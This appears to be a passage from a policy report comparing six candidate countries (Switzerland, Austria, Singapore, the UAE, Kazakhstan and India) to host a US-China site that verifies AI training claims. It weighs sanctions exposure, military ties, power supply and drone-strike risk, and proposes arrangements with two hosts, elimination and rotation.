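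The Swiss initiative to allow only UN sanctions would have been useful for a verification site. Népszava's *Rossz hírt kapott Orbán Viktor és Vlagyimir Putyin Svájcból* points out that Russia and China can veto UN sanctions, so the initiative would have severely limited the Swiss government. The United States also has a veto, so American property would have had much the same protection. Since voters rejected the initiative, China has to consider whether Switzerland would copy EU sanctions in a war over Taiwan.

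Switzerland doesn't adopt every EU sanction. It declined to adopt those imposed on Chinese officials in 2021 over abuses in Xinjiang. Its government could also promise in a headquarters agreement never to freeze the site's property, whatever sanctions it adopted.

Beijing does not seem to have rejected Switzerland as a host over its vote against stricter constitutional neutrality. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) mainly cited Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis and Swiss newspapers, and included no criticism from Chinese officials. But China would still remember Crypto AG, the Swiss encryption company that the CIA secretly controlled, and the 2025 US tariffs on Swiss goods showed how much economic pressure Washington can apply.

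### Austria

Austria offers the best legal terms for a site, judging by its agreement with the nuclear test-ban organisation. A 1955 constitutional law forbids Austria to join military alliances or allow foreign bases. Vienna also hosts the IAEA, and the United States, China and five other countries completed the Iran nuclear deal there in 2015.

But Austria belongs to the EU and has to apply EU sanctions. The regulation that immobilised Russia's reserves in December 2025 passed by majority vote, so Austria might vote against a similar freeze on China and still have to enforce it. A new treaty between Austria, the United States and China would not release Austria from that duty. The parties would need the EU to exempt the site, which would mean persuading NATO governments. Switzerland is the safer choice on this point because it can refuse to adopt EU sanctions.

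Another concern is that Austrian criminal law has long punished secret intelligence work mainly when it harms Austria, which helped make Vienna popular with foreign agents. After a spy scandal in 2024, Austrian politicians promised to widen the law. China and the United States should insist that the law cover spying on the site.

### Singapore

Singapore has close relations with both powers and takes care to keep them. China is its largest trading partner in goods, and the United States is its largest foreign investor. Singapore's forces train with both militaries. In 2015 it hosted the first meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan, and in 2018 it hosted the meeting between Trump and Kim Jong Un. In April 2025 AI researchers from the United States, China and other countries met there to agree on priorities for safety research.

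American warships and patrol aircraft use Singapore's bases under an agreement that runs until 2035. Singapore is not a treaty ally of the United States, but Chinese officers at the site would still see American warships nearby. A war in the South China Sea could make those bases targets and cut the undersea cables that would carry the site's data.

Singapore also imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022, although it normally acts only on UN resolutions. The sanctions covered electronics exports and dealings with several Russian banks. Singapore came under Chinese pressure in 2016, when customs officers in Hong Kong held nine of its armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan. Singapore got them back about two months later.

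Land and electricity are scarce. Data centres use about 7% of the country's power, and the government stopped approving new ones from 2019 to 2022. A site with 1,000 chips would fit, but one with 145,000 probably would not.

### The UAE and the attacks on Gulf data centres

Unlike Singapore, the UAE plans a data-centre campus with more than enough power to repeat the largest training runs. The campus, announced in May 2025, would be in Abu Dhabi and eventually use five gigawatts. The UAE did not join the Western sanctions on Russia, and it has also arranged exchanges of Russian and Ukrainian prisoners.

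On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres. Drones directly hit two in the UAE, and another landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to Amazon's account in WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The strikes damaged the structures and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

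Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon's data center in Bahrain because Amazon ran American military work there. Amazon declined to comment (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). A site that only checked training records would give an attacker less reason to strike, but it would need its own building, because a drone aimed at another customer's servers could also destroy the checking computer.

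Amazon's backup arrangements did not work well either. It had designed its UAE region so that if one of three groups of data centres failed, the other two could take over, but the strikes disabled two at once. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customer data in the UAE and Bahrain turned out in September to be unrecoverable. The damaged sites were still offline that month, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

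Brookings notes that no agreement with a host country can guarantee the physical safety of the computers on its territory. Hague Convention V would forbid the United States or China from bombing a neutral UAE, but it did not stop a third country that was angry with one of them from doing so.

The UAE is also close to Washington. American forces use Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi, and the country's leading AI company, G42, agreed to drop Chinese hardware to keep its access to American chips. In 2021 work stopped on a suspected Chinese military facility at an Abu Dhabi port after American officials objected. They might also object to a sealed room full of Chinese equipment. China would have even more reason to doubt the UAE as a host, because it has already given way to American pressure twice.

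### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's uranium bank is the best evidence that the United States and China could both accept a lasting site in the same country. American and Chinese negotiators also attended talks on Iran's nuclear programme in Almaty in 2013. Kazakhstan did not sanction Russia over Ukraine, and it is far from the seas where the United States and China are most likely to fight.

Kazakhstan's ties to Russia and China would worry the United States. Kazakhstan belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia, and leases Russia the Baikonur launch site and a missile test range. China is a neighbour and one of its two largest trading partners. About four-fifths of Kazakhstan's oil exports leave through a pipeline across Russia.

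The strongest argument against a verification site in Kazakhstan is the unrest of January 2022. After protests over fuel prices turned violent, the government shut down the internet across most of the country for several days and invited in about 2,500 troops from the Russian-led alliance, who left within two weeks. A register in Kazakhstan would have stopped receiving hashes during the shutdown. The uranium bank could keep operating through such a crisis because it doesn't need an internet connection to store uranium. The United States would also have seen Russia, its rival's closest partner, send soldiers to the host country.

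### India

India once performed a similar service for the United States and China. At the end of the Korean War in 1953, the two sides could not agree what to do with prisoners who refused to go home. They accepted Indian troops as guards while officials from each side explained the right to return to the prisoners. India initially held more than 22,000 men. South Korea objected so strongly to the Indian troops that American helicopters had to fly them to the camps.

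India has a large electricity system, a fast-growing data-centre industry and a tradition of staying out of alliances. It did not join the sanctions on Russia, and it hosted the global AI summit in February 2026.

China is unlikely to accept India as the host because the two countries are now rivals. Their armies fought on the disputed border in 2020, killing 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Relations have improved since late 2024, but Indian intelligence would still badly want to see a Chinese model. India also cooperates on security with the United States, Japan and Australia through the Quad, and a 2016 agreement lets Indian and American forces refuel at each other's bases.

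The United States also has leverage over India. In August 2025 it doubled its tariff on many Indian goods to 50% because India was buying Russian oil. India's conflict with Pakistan that May, in which both sides used missiles and drones, is another reason to consider other countries.

### How the six compare

The last column is a judgement about what each country could most plausibly host. That judgement assumes that the agreement explicitly mentions freezing and that both powers share control of the machines.

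| Country | Military ties | Non-UN sanctions on Russia | Main sources of pressure | Experience as a host | Power and physical risk | Possible role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No alliance or foreign bases | Yes, mostly copied from the EU | Exports to the US and EU | CERN; US–China trade and AI talks | Enough for a small site; low risk | Register and referee; the best candidate for a cluster |
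| Austria | No alliance or foreign bases | Yes, as an EU member | EU law | IAEA; test-ban data centre | Enough for a small site; low risk | Register, or a cluster if the EU exempts it |
| Singapore | US forces use its bases | Yes, its own | Trade with both powers | Summits between rivals | Little spare power; exposed in a Pacific war | Second register or standby site |
| UAE | US forces use its bases | No | American chips and protection | Prisoner exchanges | Ample planned power; attacked in 2026 | Spare copy of the register |
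| Kazakhstan | Alliance with Russia | No | Russian pipelines; Chinese trade | Uranium bank; Iran talks | Limited power; unrest and internet shutdowns | Second register |
| India | Security cooperation with the US | No | US tariffs; border dispute with China | Korean War prisoners | Large grid; conflict with Pakistan | None while the border dispute lasts |

None of the six does well on every criterion. The three that avoided sanctions on Russia have closer military ties to a great power than the two neutral European countries, Switzerland and Austria. Those two would be safer from attack but more likely to join a freeze. Switzerland looks like the best starting point because a treaty can reduce the risk of a freeze more easily than it can remove an air base.

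### What American and Chinese voices have said

No official or scholar from either country appears to have publicly proposed a host for a computer that checks training claims. Their views on wider questions give some idea of what each side might want.

China prefers to work through the United Nations. Asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The Chinese current-affairs account 玉渊谭天 also called for more countries to have a voice in its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. This preference would favour an international body in Geneva or Vienna, where the UN already has offices.

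A treaty among the United States, China and one host country might suit Trump better than a UN agency. After the Shenzhen meeting he said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

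He also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he applied that to a verification site, an American company would need an exception to build it in any of the six countries.

Scholars expect slow progress. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested that the US and China share good practices and discuss chip exports separately to improve the atmosphere (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Discussing chips separately would help the talks, but an agreement on a verification site would have to cover them because the site needs a supply of chips.

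*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter limits, overseen by a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition's council would initially have only those two members. A technical body would coordinate the checks, but each power could also verify compliance independently. Under such a plan, a third country hosting the computer would provide the site but initially have no vote on the council.

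### Two hosts instead of one

The two powers could choose a pair of countries to avoid relying on just one. China might feel safer with a second site in Kazakhstan, and the United States with one in Singapore. But both powers should control both sites jointly and treat the second as a backup. Otherwise the arrangement would have the same problem as putting one machine in each capital.

Another way to use two countries, suggested by the tribunal in The Hague, is to house the machines in Switzerland and have an official from Singapore hold one of the keys needed to release a verdict. Pressure on Switzerland alone could then stop a check but not produce a false result. However, either host could cause a delay.

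The two host countries should also be far apart. Iranian drones damaged data centres in two countries on the same day, so putting the backup across a border is not enough. Switzerland and Austria would make a poor pair because they are neighbours, and because an EU decision could freeze the Austrian site and Switzerland could then copy that decision. Switzerland and Singapore are on different continents and make their own decisions about sanctions. However, both followed much of the West's lead on sanctions in 2022, so China might ask for a third copy of the register in Kazakhstan or the UAE.

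The parties could choose hosts by elimination, as parties do with arbitrators under some arbitration rules. Each power would strike two countries from a list of six willing hosts without giving a reason. At least two would remain, and a random draw could decide which became the main site. Each power could block the hosts it feared most without having to insult them in public.

Rotating the site among host countries would limit any one host's influence, since the site would leave on a fixed date. The parties could reduce the cost of moving and reinspecting the machines by moving only when they had to buy a new generation of chips, perhaps every four years. The new host would receive the new machines, and the old site would keep running until its last check was finished.

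A country that expected to lose the site in four years would also have less reason to defend it. Switzerland protects its international organisations partly because they have brought it business and prestige for generations. The parties could therefore keep the register in one place, with copies elsewhere, and move only the trusted cluster.
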